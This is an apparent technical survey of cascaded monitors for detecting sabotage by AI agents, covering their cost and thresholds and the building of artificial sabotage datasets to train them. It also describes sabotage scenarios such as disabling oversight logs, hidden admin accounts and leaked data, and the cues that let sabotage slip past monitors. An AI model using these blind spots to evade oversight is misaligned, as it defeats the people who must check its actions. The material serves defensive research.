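Suppose a cheap monitor catches 95% of harmful sessions and flags 10% of harmless ones. It passes every session it flags to an expensive monitor, which catches 80% of the harmful sessions it receives and flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. If 100 of a million sessions are harmful, the cheap monitor escalates 95 harmful sessions and 99,990 harmless ones. The expensive monitor then flags 76 of the harmful sessions and about 500 of the harmless ones. The cascade therefore catches 76% of harmful sessions at a false alarm rate of 0.05%, and about one alarm in eight is real.

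The cascade can never catch more than t₁, because t₂ can't exceed 1. The cheap monitor clears five of the harmful sessions, and improving the expensive monitor won't catch them. In this example, a perfect expensive monitor would raise the catch rate to 95%, while a perfect cheap monitor would raise it only to 80%. But if the cheap monitor caught only 60%, the cascade could catch at most 60%, however good the expensive monitor was.

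If the expensive monitor costs 100 times as much as the cheap one, the cascade costs about 11% as much as running the expensive monitor on everything. Escalations account for about 10 of those 11 points, and nearly all the escalated sessions are harmless. Halving the cheap monitor's false alarm rate would therefore save much more than halving its price. Savings in practice can be smaller. McKenzie and colleagues matched the performance of some language-model monitors at a half to a third of the cost by adding a probe.

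Running a cheap monitor first saves money if c₁ + e × c₂ is less than c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs per session of the cheap and expensive monitors and e is the share of sessions escalated. The share of sessions the cheap monitor clears must therefore exceed c₁/c₂. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) derives this condition for language-model services in general, and cautions that it only determines whether one particular stage is worth keeping. In its example, three models cost 1, 2 and 100 per query. The first wastes money because it never settles a query, but the second settles 99% of them, so the whole cascade still costs only 4 per query, compared with 100 for using the strongest model alone.

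A monitor's cost also depends on how often it rereads the record. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines cost as the number of tokens a monitor reads and writes, multiplied by their prices. For a session of 50 steps with 1,000 tokens each, a monitor that reads every step once reads 50,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole record after every step reads 1,275,000. If the cheap monitor tends to escalate long sessions, a budget based on the average session will be too low.

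### Testing the second monitor on the right sessions

The rates t₂ and f₂ apply only to sessions that the cheap monitor has escalated. A tester might instead measure the expensive monitor on all sessions and find that it catches 80% and falsely flags 0.5%. Multiplying those figures by the cheap monitor's rates gives roughly the right catch rate, since the true figure must be between 75% and 80%. The false alarm rate is much less certain. It is 0.05% if the monitors' false alarms are independent, but it could be as high as 0.5% if the same harmless sessions, such as those of security engineers testing their own systems, set off both monitors. In the service above, that would mean 5,000 false alarms instead of 500.

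The timing of alerts also matters. Felicia and colleagues tested a monitor with 847 pattern-matching rules that flagged 86% of the sessions in which an agent went rogue, but over three-quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. If such a monitor were the first stage of a cascade and the expensive monitor read only the record up to the alert, the expensive monitor would clear many of these sessions because the record would not yet show anything wrong. The 86% would then badly overstate t₁.

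### Random audits

A developer can't tell from the alarms how many harmful sessions the cheap monitor cleared. The 76 catches would look the same if the cheap monitor had missed 500 instead of five. One remedy is to also send the expensive monitor a random sample of the cleared sessions. OpenAI's monitoring system also uses random sampling.

Auditing 5% of the cleared sessions catches very little extra sabotage. The cheap monitor misses 5% of harmful sessions, 5% of those end up in the sample, and the expensive monitor catches 80% of them:

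0.05 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points

Even this is probably optimistic, because sabotage that got past one monitor is likely to be harder for the other to spot. The audit also gives the expensive monitor about 45,000 more sessions to read, an increase of 45%. If the monitor falsely flags 0.5% of these too, that adds 225 false alarms.

The audit is much more useful as a measurement. Because the sample is random, each confirmed case of sabotage in it represents about 25 that the cheap monitor missed. If an agent had found a blind spot and used it in 1,000 of the million sessions, the audit would find about 40 of them. Small miss rates are much harder to measure. If the audit found nothing in a million sessions, the cheap monitor could still have missed as many as 75 harmful ones, at 95% confidence. With 75 misses, it would have caught 95 of 170 harmful sessions, or 56%.

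Audits also make repeated sabotage risky. The audit has a 4% chance of catching each harmful session that the cheap monitor clears. An agent that needs 50 such sessions to do damage therefore has an 87% chance of being caught at least once, compared with 4% for an agent that needs only one.

### One threshold or two

The worked example uses one threshold. The cheap monitor escalates every session that scores above it, and only the expensive monitor raises alarms. In a two-threshold design, the cheap monitor clears sessions below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one directly, and escalates those in between to the expensive monitor.

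*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a two-threshold cascade for detecting prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. A probe, which uses less compute than a language model, decides the prompts that score below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and the language model decides the rest. The simplest way to set the thresholds is to put them at equal distances on either side of the probe's normal cutoff. Choosing them separately works better, because misses and false alarms are not equally harmful and the probe may be more reliable at one end of its range. The procedure for choosing them starts by sending every prompt to the language model. It then moves prompts to the probe from the two ends of the score range, each time picking the end where this adds less error per language model call saved.

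Sending more prompts to the language model stops helping after a point, because the probe is sometimes right when the language model is wrong. The cascade made the fewest errors when it escalated less than 10% of prompts, although the error bars are wide.

When harm is rare, the upper threshold saves almost nothing. Suppose that in the worked example, 30 of the 100 harmful sessions and 0.1% of the harmless ones score above the upper threshold, so the cheap monitor flags them directly. The table compares this design with the others, assuming that the expensive monitor's rates are the same on everything it reads.

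| Design | Sessions the expensive monitor reads | Harmful sessions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive monitor reads everything | 1,000,000 | 80 | 5,000 |
| One threshold | 100,000 | 76 | 500 |
| One threshold and a 5% random audit | 145,000 | 76.2 | 725 |
| Two thresholds | 99,000 | 82 | 1,500 |

Trusting the highest scores reduces the expensive monitor's work by only 1%. It catches six harmful sessions that the expensive monitor would have cleared, but it triples the number of false alarms. Speed is a better reason for an upper threshold, since the system can stop an agent before the expensive monitor has reviewed the session. The system could also pause the agent and escalate the session anyway.

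### A fixed number of human reviews

At ten minutes each, the 576 alarms from the one-threshold cascade would take reviewers 96 hours. If they have time for only 200, the developer has to set at least one of the monitors to flag fewer cases.

If both monitors' scores are normally distributed and their errors are independent, raising only the expensive monitor's threshold reduces the catch rate from 76% to 63%. Raising the cheap monitor's threshold as well can give a higher catch rate. In each row below, the expensive monitor's threshold is as low as the 200 reviews allow.

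| Harmless sessions escalated | Cheap monitor's catch rate | Cascade's catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 58% |
| 10% | 95% | 63% |
| 5% | 90% | 66% |
| 3% | 85% | 67% |
| 1% | 73% | 64% |

Escalating 3% of sessions instead of 10% catches more sabotage and cuts the expensive monitor's work by 70%. Because fewer harmless sessions reach the expensive monitor and raise false alarms, it can use a lower threshold. At 1%, the cheap monitor misses enough sabotage to outweigh this benefit.

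All these cascades, like votes, ignore how far a score is above the cheap monitor's threshold, but the Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that the final decision should use both monitors' scores. If both monitors read every session and the developer ranked sessions by the best weighted sum of their scores, 200 reviews would catch about 80% of the sabotage. Escalating only the 10% of sessions that the cheap monitor scored highest, and ranking those by the weighted sum, would lower that by about one percentage point. The gain from using both scores would be smaller if the monitors' errors were correlated.

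A fixed budget implies how many reviews one more catch is worth. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that limiting the share of cases a cascade escalates is equivalent to adding some fixed penalty for each escalation, and the same reasoning applies to human reviewers. In the cascade that escalates 10% of harmless sessions, catching one more case of sabotage takes about 14 extra reviews when the budget is 200 and about 55 when it is 576. A developer who thinks one more catch is worth more than 14 reviews should therefore increase a budget of 200.

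Thresholds chosen for last month's traffic may send more alarms to review than this month's budget allows. If a new product doubles the number of false alarms, the queue grows until the developer raises a threshold and accepts more misses. Reviewing only the 200 highest-ranked alarms keeps the workload constant, but real sabotage can then go unreviewed if enough harmless sessions look more suspicious.

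## How artificial examples of sabotage are made and labelled

The worked examples so far used invented catch rates. A developer needs sessions that contain sabotage to measure real catch rates or to train a better monitor, but ordinary use of agents produces very few that anyone can identify.

### Why real examples are scarce

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several leading models. In deployment at that time, the most common failures were simple deceptions, such as an agent claiming to have finished a task when it hadn't. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and rated no real session at its highest severity level. About 1,000 sessions set off a moderate alert, many of them from employees testing the system.

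These figures leave out any misconduct the monitor missed. A training set built from the alerts would mostly contain the kinds of misconduct that the monitor already detects.

OpenAI has since disclosed more real cases, in which its agents weakened or switched off alerts from a monitoring system during two internal coding tasks (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). But a training set needs hundreds of cases. Storf and colleagues generated 1,000 sessions with each of their two methods because the ranking of candidate monitors stopped changing much at about that size. Half of the sessions were harmful. If one real session in 10,000 is harmful, a developer would have to search about five million sessions to find 500 harmful ones.

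The same shortage affects the testing of safeguards. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system in which a separate agent, the reviewer, approves or denies any action that would take a coding agent outside its sandbox, the restricted environment it works in. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval and the reviewer denied seven. Real traffic was enough to measure how often the reviewer let ordinary work continue, but it contained too few dangerous situations to measure safety, so the researchers used artificial ones.

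### Faults inserted into ordinary code

One way to get an example whose label is certain is to take ordinary work and deliberately add a flaw. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI did this to train CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. Most of CriticGPT's training data came from this procedure.

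The description of a bug gives people something definite to check. To train a critic, contractors had to compare several critiques of the same code, and they often disagreed about which was better when there was no known bug. They agreed much more when they had a description of the bug and could see which critiques had found it.

To make the bugs harder to find, McAleese and colleagues let the contractors run a critic on the altered code and asked them to confirm that the critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They didn't enforce this strictly, but the bugs became noticeably harder for both the critics and the research team.

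A critic might also learn to recognise edited code without understanding what was wrong with it, for instance if the contractors' coding style differed from ChatGPT's. The researchers checked for this by training classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers struggled, which suggests that there were no obvious signs of editing. Larger ones did better, but that may be because they were better at finding the bugs.

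The inserted bugs were more severe on average than ChatGPT's own errors and harder for people to find, although the comparison included only natural bugs that a person had already caught. CriticGPT learned not to report many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A monitor trained on artificial sabotage could likewise learn to ignore kinds of sabotage that the people who made the examples didn't think of.

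McAleese and colleagues thought that having models insert the bugs would produce errors closer to the ones models make naturally, but they left this to future work. Their critic read only short pieces of code. OpenAI later trained a reviewer that can search a whole repository and run code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the 2024 critic was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. They tested the newer reviewer partly on problems that people had already confirmed in OpenAI's own code. These are real examples, but testing on them can't show whether anything new the reviewer reports is correct.

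### Training data from a written list

Language models can write examples much faster than contractors can. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used model-written examples to train classifiers at Anthropic that stop people from getting information about weapons of mass destruction out of a chatbot. They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the chatbot may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the permitted categories include explaining school chemistry and listing common medications, while the forbidden ones include acquiring restricted chemicals.

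A model then writes requests covering the categories on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers to each. Most chatbots would refuse to write the harmful answers, so Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. It still refuses sometimes, so another model removes the refusals, which would otherwise be labelled as harmful answers and teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

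Next, the researchers make more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting the existing ones with known tricks for getting round safeguards. These changes preserve the meaning, so each new version can keep the original's label. Models also write new attacks based on descriptions of old ones. Finally, the researchers add harmless material from contractors, not from users' conversations.

The permitted categories are meant to prevent false alarms. If the harmless examples were all about cooking and travel, a classifier could separate them from the harmful ones by flagging everything about chemistry. Including questions about school chemistry forces it to distinguish harmless chemistry from harmful chemistry. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list of categories and generate new data.

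Sabotage is harder to specify this way. If an answer explains how to acquire a restricted chemical, the harm is visible in the answer itself. But an agent that deletes a log file may be committing sabotage or doing routine maintenance, depending on its task. Artificial examples for a monitor therefore have to be whole sessions, including the user's request, the tool calls and their results.

### STRIDE: one model writes the whole session

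Storf and colleagues adapted Anthropic's method to scheming. Their constitution is a single definition, which requires both that the agent pursues a goal that conflicts with its task and that it deliberately conceals this. The definition excludes cases where reasonable people might disagree about how serious or intentional the behaviour was.

They turned this definition into sessions in two ways. One method, STRIDE, has a language model write a complete session in a single response and then revise it:

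1. A scenario specifies the setting, the user's task and, for a harmful session, the agent's hidden aim. There are 77 settings, 376 tasks and 73 hidden aims, grouped so that they fit together.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, writes the session, including the results of every tool call. In a harmful session, the agent must achieve its hidden aim without mentioning it anywhere, even in its written reasoning. In a harmless one, it just does the task honestly.
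3. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, rates the session's realism from 1 to 10. Its prompt comes from a supposed researcher who can't remember whether the session is real or artificial, and asks for evidence both ways.
4. If the score is below 7, Gemini receives the feedback and rewrites the session. Most sessions pass within three or four rounds, and the limit is 15.
5. For a harmful session, Gemini then lists the messages that contain the misconduct.
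6. Claude Sonnet 4 checks the session against the scenario and, if it is harmful, against this list. Only sessions with perfect scores on every check stay in the dataset.

The session in which an agent trimmed a safety benchmark came from STRIDE. The evidence attached to the session includes the script and the final message to the user.

At first, the realism judge often found the misconduct itself unrealistic, and the rewrites then removed it from sessions that were supposed to contain it. Storf and colleagues solved this by instructing the models to ignore the misaligned actions when judging and improving realism. As a result, the realism score provides little evidence about whether an agent would really commit sabotage that way.

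### Gloom: an agent in a simulated environment

STRIDE's writer produces both the agent's commands and their results, so nothing unexpected happens to the agent unless the writer makes it up. Gloom divides this work between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one acting as the agent and the other simulating the computer it uses.

Before a session starts, a model expands the definition of scheming into a detailed description, devises varied tasks with suitable tools, and writes several possible behaviours for each task. A harmful behaviour specifies what the agent should secretly do. A harmless one may tell the agent to be clumsy or make mistakes, so that a monitor has to distinguish accidents from sabotage. Having several behaviours per task helps prevent the same simple trick from appearing in every session.

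The agent then calls a tool, and the simulator writes the output, including any error messages and changes to files. They take turns until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit, typically 15 to 20 turns. The simulator is neutral and only responds to what the agent does. This reverses the arrangement in Bloom, the evaluation tool that Gloom builds on, where the environment tries to bring out a certain behaviour in a neutral agent.

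After the session, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges it on 26 points. The most important for filtering is whether the agent did what it was instructed to do. In one example, an agent repairs a financial company's slow database. Most of its changes are real improvements, but one regularly sends customers' data to an outside server under the pretext of performance monitoring.

| | STRIDE | Gloom |
|---|---|---|
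| Who writes the session | One model, in a single response | Two copies of a model, in turn |
| Median number of turns | 12 | 10 |
| Typical length in tokens | 4,500 | 21,800 |
| Tool calls per agent message | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Where the sabotage usually is | In a few tool calls | Often spread over several steps |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also served as one of the monitors in the experiments. If it recognises its own style of sabotage more easily, its results on Gloom would overstate its ability as a monitor. The researchers' separate test set is less vulnerable to this problem because it includes agents from three companies.

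### Difficult examples with reliable labels

Storf and colleagues wanted their data to be diverse, realistic, reliably labelled and difficult. Diversity prevents a monitor from learning only a few methods of sabotage. But some kinds of sabotage are hard to include because models refuse to write or read about them. The researchers chose Gemini 2.5 Pro for STRIDE partly because it seldom refused. They also removed sessions with content about chemical, biological or nuclear dangers because these could make a monitor refuse to give a score.

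Realism matters because a monitor may learn quirks of artificial text that don't occur in real sessions. Producing the harmless sessions with the same method as the harmful ones prevents a monitor from separating the two groups just by detecting that a session is artificial, but it can still rely on a quirk that is more common in the harmful sessions.

It is difficult to make examples that are both challenging and reliably labelled. Obvious sabotage is easy to label but doesn't challenge the monitor, and the better an agent hides sabotage, the harder it is to be sure that there is any. In the trimmed benchmark, for example, an honest agent with poor judgement could have removed the duplicates in the same way. Even the agent's written reasoning gives an innocent explanation, because STRIDE's instructions prohibit any mention of the hidden aim. The session is labelled "harmful" because the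 scenario required the writer to make the agent cheat. A monitor that gives the session a low score is therefore wrong according to the label, though a careful human reviewer might agree with the monitor.

### Filters with extra information

Models don't always follow instructions to commit sabotage, so a developer needs to filter out sessions that were meant to contain it but don't. The obvious filter is another language model that decides whether each session contains sabotage, but this is the same task the monitor performs.

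Suppose 500 sessions all contain sabotage, and the filter and the monitor both recognise the same 350. The filter discards the other 150 as mislabelled. The monitor then catches 100% of the remaining sessions, although it caught only 70% of the original 500. Training the monitor on the filtered set won't teach it to recognise the other 150, because the set no longer includes them. If the filter and monitor made independent mistakes, the filter would still discard 150 correctly labelled examples, but the monitor would catch about 70% of the rest, matching its true catch rate.

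The same problem can affect harmless sessions. If a filter discards the ones that look suspicious, the monitor's false alarm rate will appear lower than it is.

Storf and colleagues get around this by showing the filter the agent's secret instructions, which the pipelines remove before any monitor reads the session. The filter then only has to check whether the agent carried out a particular plan, rather than discover sabotage. For the trimmed benchmark, it can look for a change that makes the safety test easier, and will find it in the script. Gloom's judge also has instructions not to reject sabotage for being well hidden, as long as it is really there.

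McAleese and colleagues' contractors had a similar advantage because they had inserted each bug and knew where it was, so they could keep the bugs that the critic missed. Trębacz and colleagues, writing about code review, also note that automated checks during training can use extra information about a task, while a reviewer in everyday use often has to infer what the developer wanted.

A filter with extra information can make the opposite mistake. Information about a plan can lead it to classify innocent actions as part of that plan and approve a session as an example of sabotage when it contains none. STRIDE reduces this risk by checking that the messages and actions listed as evidence appear in the session. The extra information is also less useful for sessions meant to be harmless, because it would not help the filter detect harmful actions that the agent took without instructions.

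### Labels from tests

For some kinds of sabotage, a program can assign the label without a language model's judgement. Storf and colleagues did this for their test set, which they built with ControlArena, open-source software in which agents run real commands in sandboxes. If an agent's secret task was to sabotage a monitoring function, for example, a program ran that function afterwards to check what it did. Sessions with no secret task counted as harmless.

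Labels assigned by a program can't inherit a language model's blind spots, but they only work for sabotage whose success a program can verify. A program can check for a hidden account or a leaked file, but it would be much harder to check for biased advice, or for research that an agent deliberately did a little worse than it could have.

The researchers excluded the 49% of secret-task runs that failed the check, because they couldn't distinguish an agent that had tried the secret task and failed from one that had ignored it. If all these runs were labelled harmful, a monitor would be penalised for not finding sabotage that never happened. Labelling them all harmless would count an alarm about a real attempt as false.

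Excluding failed attempts could make the catch rate look too high or too low. The test set contains 3,750 harmful sessions, so if the researchers kept every success, they excluded about 3,600 runs. Suppose half of those were real attempts, and a monitor catches 80% of the successful sabotage. If failed attempts tend to be clumsy and the monitor catches 95% of them, its catch rate for all attempts is 85%. If agents instead tend to give up early and leave little evidence, and the monitor catches only 30% of failed attempts, the overall rate is 64%.

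Failed sabotage attempts are especially valuable to a developer, because catching one can reveal a dangerous agent before it does any damage. Storf and colleagues suggest that these attempts could be useful as difficult examples, but someone would first need a reliable way to identify them.

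## Experiments on training monitors with artificial examples

A developer who has labelled sessions can use them in several ways. The simplest is to write several prompts, run the monitor with each, and keep the one that best separates harmful sessions from harmless ones. Refining a prompt takes more work, because a person or another model studies the monitor's mistakes and rewrites the instructions to prevent them. Both methods leave the model itself unchanged, whereas fine-tuning adjusts its weights to bring its scores on the examples closer to the correct ones. Training a probe also leaves the language model unchanged, and fits only a small classifier that takes its activations as input.

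A prompt can only draw on abilities the model already has. Fine-tuning might add new ones, but it can also lead to overfitting, where a monitor gets better at its training examples but no better, or even worse, at anything else. This is a particular worry with artificial examples because the monitor may learn their quirks.

### Fifteen prompts and three models

Storf and colleagues compared these methods using the 2,000 artificial sessions from STRIDE and Gloom. They tested the resulting monitors on 7,500 sessions in which agents had run real commands, 1,500 from each of five environments:

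| Environment | Ordinary task | Secret task |
|---|---|---|
| BashBench | Extract errors from log files | Download and run a malicious script |
| Infrastructure-as-Code | Set up cloud storage | Add a hidden administrator account |
| RogueEval | Change the code that runs a model | Switch off the logging used for oversight |
| AgentDojo | Transfer money with banking tools | Leak account details |
| SHADE Arena | Schedule a meeting by email | Forward private emails to an outsider |

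The measure was partial AUROC up to a false alarm rate of 20%, on which guessing scores 0.1.

The search covered 15 prompts. Six language models each wrote two after reading the definition of scheming, and the researchers wrote the other three. They ran every prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The combination of prompt and model that did best on the Gloom sessions scored 0.853 on the test set, and the one that did best on the STRIDE sessions scored 0.866.

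So artificial sessions were good enough to pick a monitor that works on more realistic ones. The ranking of the prompts also roughly carried over. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, prompts that ranked higher on STRIDE also did better on the test set. On Gloom, the top prompt did slightly worse on the test set than the middle one, but the difference was within the margin of error.

The format of the monitor's answer mattered more than the wording of its instructions. On artificial sessions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 0.27 when it had to answer yes or no, 0.50 when the researchers averaged five such answers, and 0.905 when it gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

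A monitor with a partial AUROC of 0.87 can still raise many false alarms. For example, one that gave a 10 to every harmful session and to 5.2% of harmless ones would score 0.87, but even at its strictest threshold it would raise about 52,000 false alarms in a million sessions.

### Where refinement stopped helping

Storf and colleagues refined a prompt by hand, starting by grouping the monitor's errors by theme, such as treating an agent's openness as proof of honesty. They then looked for another monitor that had judged those sessions correctly and used its written reasoning to work out why. They wrote five versions of the prompt with that idea added, ranging from a gentle hint to a strict rule, and kept the version that did best on separate validation sessions.

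This procedure produced real gains on the test set when it started from a one-sentence prompt, but usually none when it started from the best prompt in the search. After three rounds, correcting one kind of error mostly created another. For instance, telling the monitor to be more suspicious of deleted files makes it more suspicious in every session, not just those where it had missed something.

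Two programs that rewrite prompts automatically, GEPA and MIPROv2, did not improve test scores when they started from the best prompts, and sometimes lowered them. GEPA has a second model diagnose failures and propose new wording, while MIPROv2 searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples.

One prompt that GEPA produced shows how overfitting can happen. It is dozens of lines long and includes separate advice on recruitment, content moderation and resource allocation. A model inventing workplaces might well come up with these topics, but the test environments consist of shell commands, cloud settings, evaluation code, emails and bank transfers.

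The one exception to the pattern was on STRIDE, where refining a prompt by hand gave a statistically significant improvement over the best prompt from the search. Storf and colleagues think STRIDE may tolerate more optimisation than Gloom, but they tried several methods on two datasets, so one significant result could also be luck. The highest test score they list is 0.895, for a short prompt they refined by hand from a single sentence. Picking a prompt by its test score makes it look somewhat better than it is, and a prompt taken straight from the search reached 0.889.

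The automatic programs require each answer to be marked right or wrong, so they optimized for scores on the correct side of 5 rather than for a high partial AUROC. This disadvantage can't fully explain why their results levelled off, because the researchers used partial AUROC to choose among their hand-refined prompts, and those results levelled off too.

### Fine-tuning Kimi K2.6

When companies let customers fine-tune their leading models, they screen the training data, and their filters rejected sessions about scheming. Storf and colleagues therefore ran a pilot on Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI. They trained it on all 2,000 artificial sessions, with 1 as the correct answer for harmless sessions and 10 for harmful ones. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

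Choosing the best of the 15 prompts raised Kimi's partial AUROC by 0.19. The fine-tuned model scored 0.907, within the confidence interval for the best prompt (0.897 to 0.917). Refining the prompt by hand or with GEPA didn't significantly improve on the best of the 15 either.

| Environment | Kimi before optimisation | Best of 15 prompts | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BashBench | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
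| AgentDojo | 0.731 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Infrastructure-as-Code | 0.922 | 0.937 | 0.943 |
| RogueEval | 0.433 | 0.749 | 0.737 |
| SHADE Arena | 0.479 | 0.784 | 0.826 |

These figures are not comparable with those for the other models because the pilot left out sessions longer than 24,000 tokens, which are probably harder. This excluded 45% of the SHADE Arena sessions.

The pilot is weak evidence about what fine-tuning could achieve with more effort. It used one model, one training set and one LoRA configuration, and the training changed the weights very little. The researchers tried five learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, and chose 0.0000005. The model did best on validation sessions after 20 of the 124 steps, or about 640 examples. The optimiser, AdamW, typically moves each trained weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, so by then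 those weights had moved by about 0.00001 at most.

Higher learning rates changed the model more but made its scores less useful. At the highest rate, 87% of its scores on validation sessions were 1 or 10 by step 80. With so many tied scores, a monitor can't rank suspicious sessions by how suspicious they are, and partial AUROC depends on that ranking. The obvious remedy is to train on graded scores, so that a clumsy but honest session might get a 3 and well-hidden sabotage an 8. Storf and colleagues hadn't tried this, and they describe their result as a lower bound on what fine-tuning can do.

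### Testing the explanations for the ceiling

So many methods may have ended up at about the same level because the artificial sessions were too narrow or had too many quirks. To test this, Storf and colleagues optimised a monitor on 1,000 sessions from the test environments, which they kept out of the test set. They searched over prompts and models, then did one round of refinement by hand. The monitor scored 0.81 (confidence interval 0.79 to 0.83). They call this comparable to the best monitors chosen on artificial data, and conclude that the difference between artificial and realistic sessions can't fully explain the ceiling.

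It is odd that the score of 0.81 is lower than 0.853 and 0.866. If the search covered the same prompts and models, it could have picked the combination that scored 0.866, and more relevant data should have made that choice easier. The 1,000 sessions came from only some of the five environments, so the search may have picked a prompt that did badly in the others. This particular search therefore went wrong somewhere, so the experiment doesn't show how well a monitor could do with plenty of realistic data from every environment.

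Prompting could be what limits the monitor, because each new instruction affects every session. Fine-tuning can make narrower changes, so a clear gain from it would have supported this explanation. Fine-tuning produced no clear gain in the pilot, but it changed the model too little to rule the explanation out.

Another possibility is that the records don't contain enough information. STRIDE and Gloom produce very different sessions and yet led to similar ceilings, which points to something they share, and in both cases the monitors saw only the agent's actions. When the researchers also let monitors read the agent's chain of thought, detection improved for sessions in which the agent revealed its secret task there and left no corresponding evidence in its tool calls. No amount of training on actions alone would help with those sessions. (An agent with its own reasons for sabotage might not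 be so frank in its reasoning as one that had just been given a secret task.)

The results for Kimi fit this explanation better than the others. Optimised monitors were nearly perfect in BashBench and AgentDojo, while no method scored above 0.84 in RogueEval and SHADE Arena. All of these scores came from the same training data, so the highest score a monitor can reach seems to depend heavily on the kind of sabotage.

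The monitors' written reasoning suggests that they tended to miss sabotage when the agent openly disclosed a suspicious action and described it as harmless, offered a plausible technical reason, or seemed only to be overly helpful. They often caught it by noticing needlessly complicated code or a mismatch between what the agent told the user and what it did. Sometimes the agent revealed the sabotage by writing in a code comment that a change should be "subtle". A more careful saboteur would leave out such comments, so the test scores may slightly overstate the monitors' ability.

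### Classifiers that learned one forbidden subject

Training clearly helped Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025. These language models were fine-tuned on the artificial conversations from the previous section, and they block forbidden requests and answers about weapons.

The researchers built two systems. For the prototype, they fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered 405 people up to $15,000 each to get past it with a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them made a serious attempt, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, but none found a method that worked on all ten. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, which made it useless in practice.

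For the improved system, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to detect information about chemical weapons. They added many more harmless categories to the training data and reset the thresholds. The chatbot's own safety training blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts that used tricks absent from the training data, and adding the classifiers raised this to over 95%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the share refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers also made the chatbot 23.7% more expensive to run.

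Sharma and colleagues compared their fine-tuned Haiku classifiers with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they prompted but did not fine-tune. They tried giving Sonnet plain instructions, having it write out its reasoning, and including 32 examples from the training data in its prompt. The Haiku classifiers blocked more attacks than Sonnet did with any of these methods, refused fewer ordinary conversations and cost less. Classifiers also generally caught more attacks when they were larger, had more training data, or were trained on examples that had been varied in more ways.

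That last finding is consistent with Storf and colleagues' decision to stop at 1,000 sessions per method, because ranking 15 prompts takes far less data than teaching a model something new.

The strongest evidence of robustness comes from a different system than the evidence of few false alarms. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, while the figures for the improved system come from automated tests. Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against a version of the improved system trained on the original subject. This version let even fewer through than the prototype and had a false alarm rate of 1.74%. But the participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and they might have found other weaknesses in the improved system if they had attacked it.

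### Probes trained on artificial conversations

A probe has to be trained because nobody can give it instructions. McKenzie and colleagues used only artificial examples, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, to train probes to recognise high-stakes conversations. They then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and messages people had written to provoke harmful answers.

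The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on these datasets. They performed about as well as language-model monitors with about 8 to 12 billion parameters, although prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better. When fine-tuned on the same artificial data, Llama-3.1-8B did well, but the larger Gemma-3-12B did worse than the probes. The fine-tuning results varied considerably with the random starting point.

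Adding 32 real examples from the dataset in question noticeably improved the probes, and with more they overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. Even when 256 real examples were available, probes trained on both real and artificial examples did better than probes trained on real ones alone. Half of the 32 examples were high-stakes, so a developer training a sabotage monitor the same way would need 16 confirmed cases of sabotage from its own traffic.

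The tests were easier than real use in one respect. GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the outside datasets, and McKenzie and colleagues discarded conversations it rated as ambiguous. The probes may therefore have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes, though people who checked some of the labels mostly agreed with GPT-4o.

McKenzie and colleagues also wrote roughly 100 conversations designed to confuse the probes. One probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but stopped doing so when they removed the word "emergency". It could also miss a request for help with "responsible money laundering". Probes can learn such shortcuts from artificial training data. The first examples the researchers got from GPT-4o relied heavily on particular words to signal the stakes. They filtered out the worst cases, but some of this reliance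 remained.

### Short training data and long inputs

Agent sessions can be very long, and training on long examples takes a lot of compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows that probes trained only on short examples can do badly on long ones. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using prompts of under 10,000 tokens. They then hid similar requests among whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

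| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (weighted average) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
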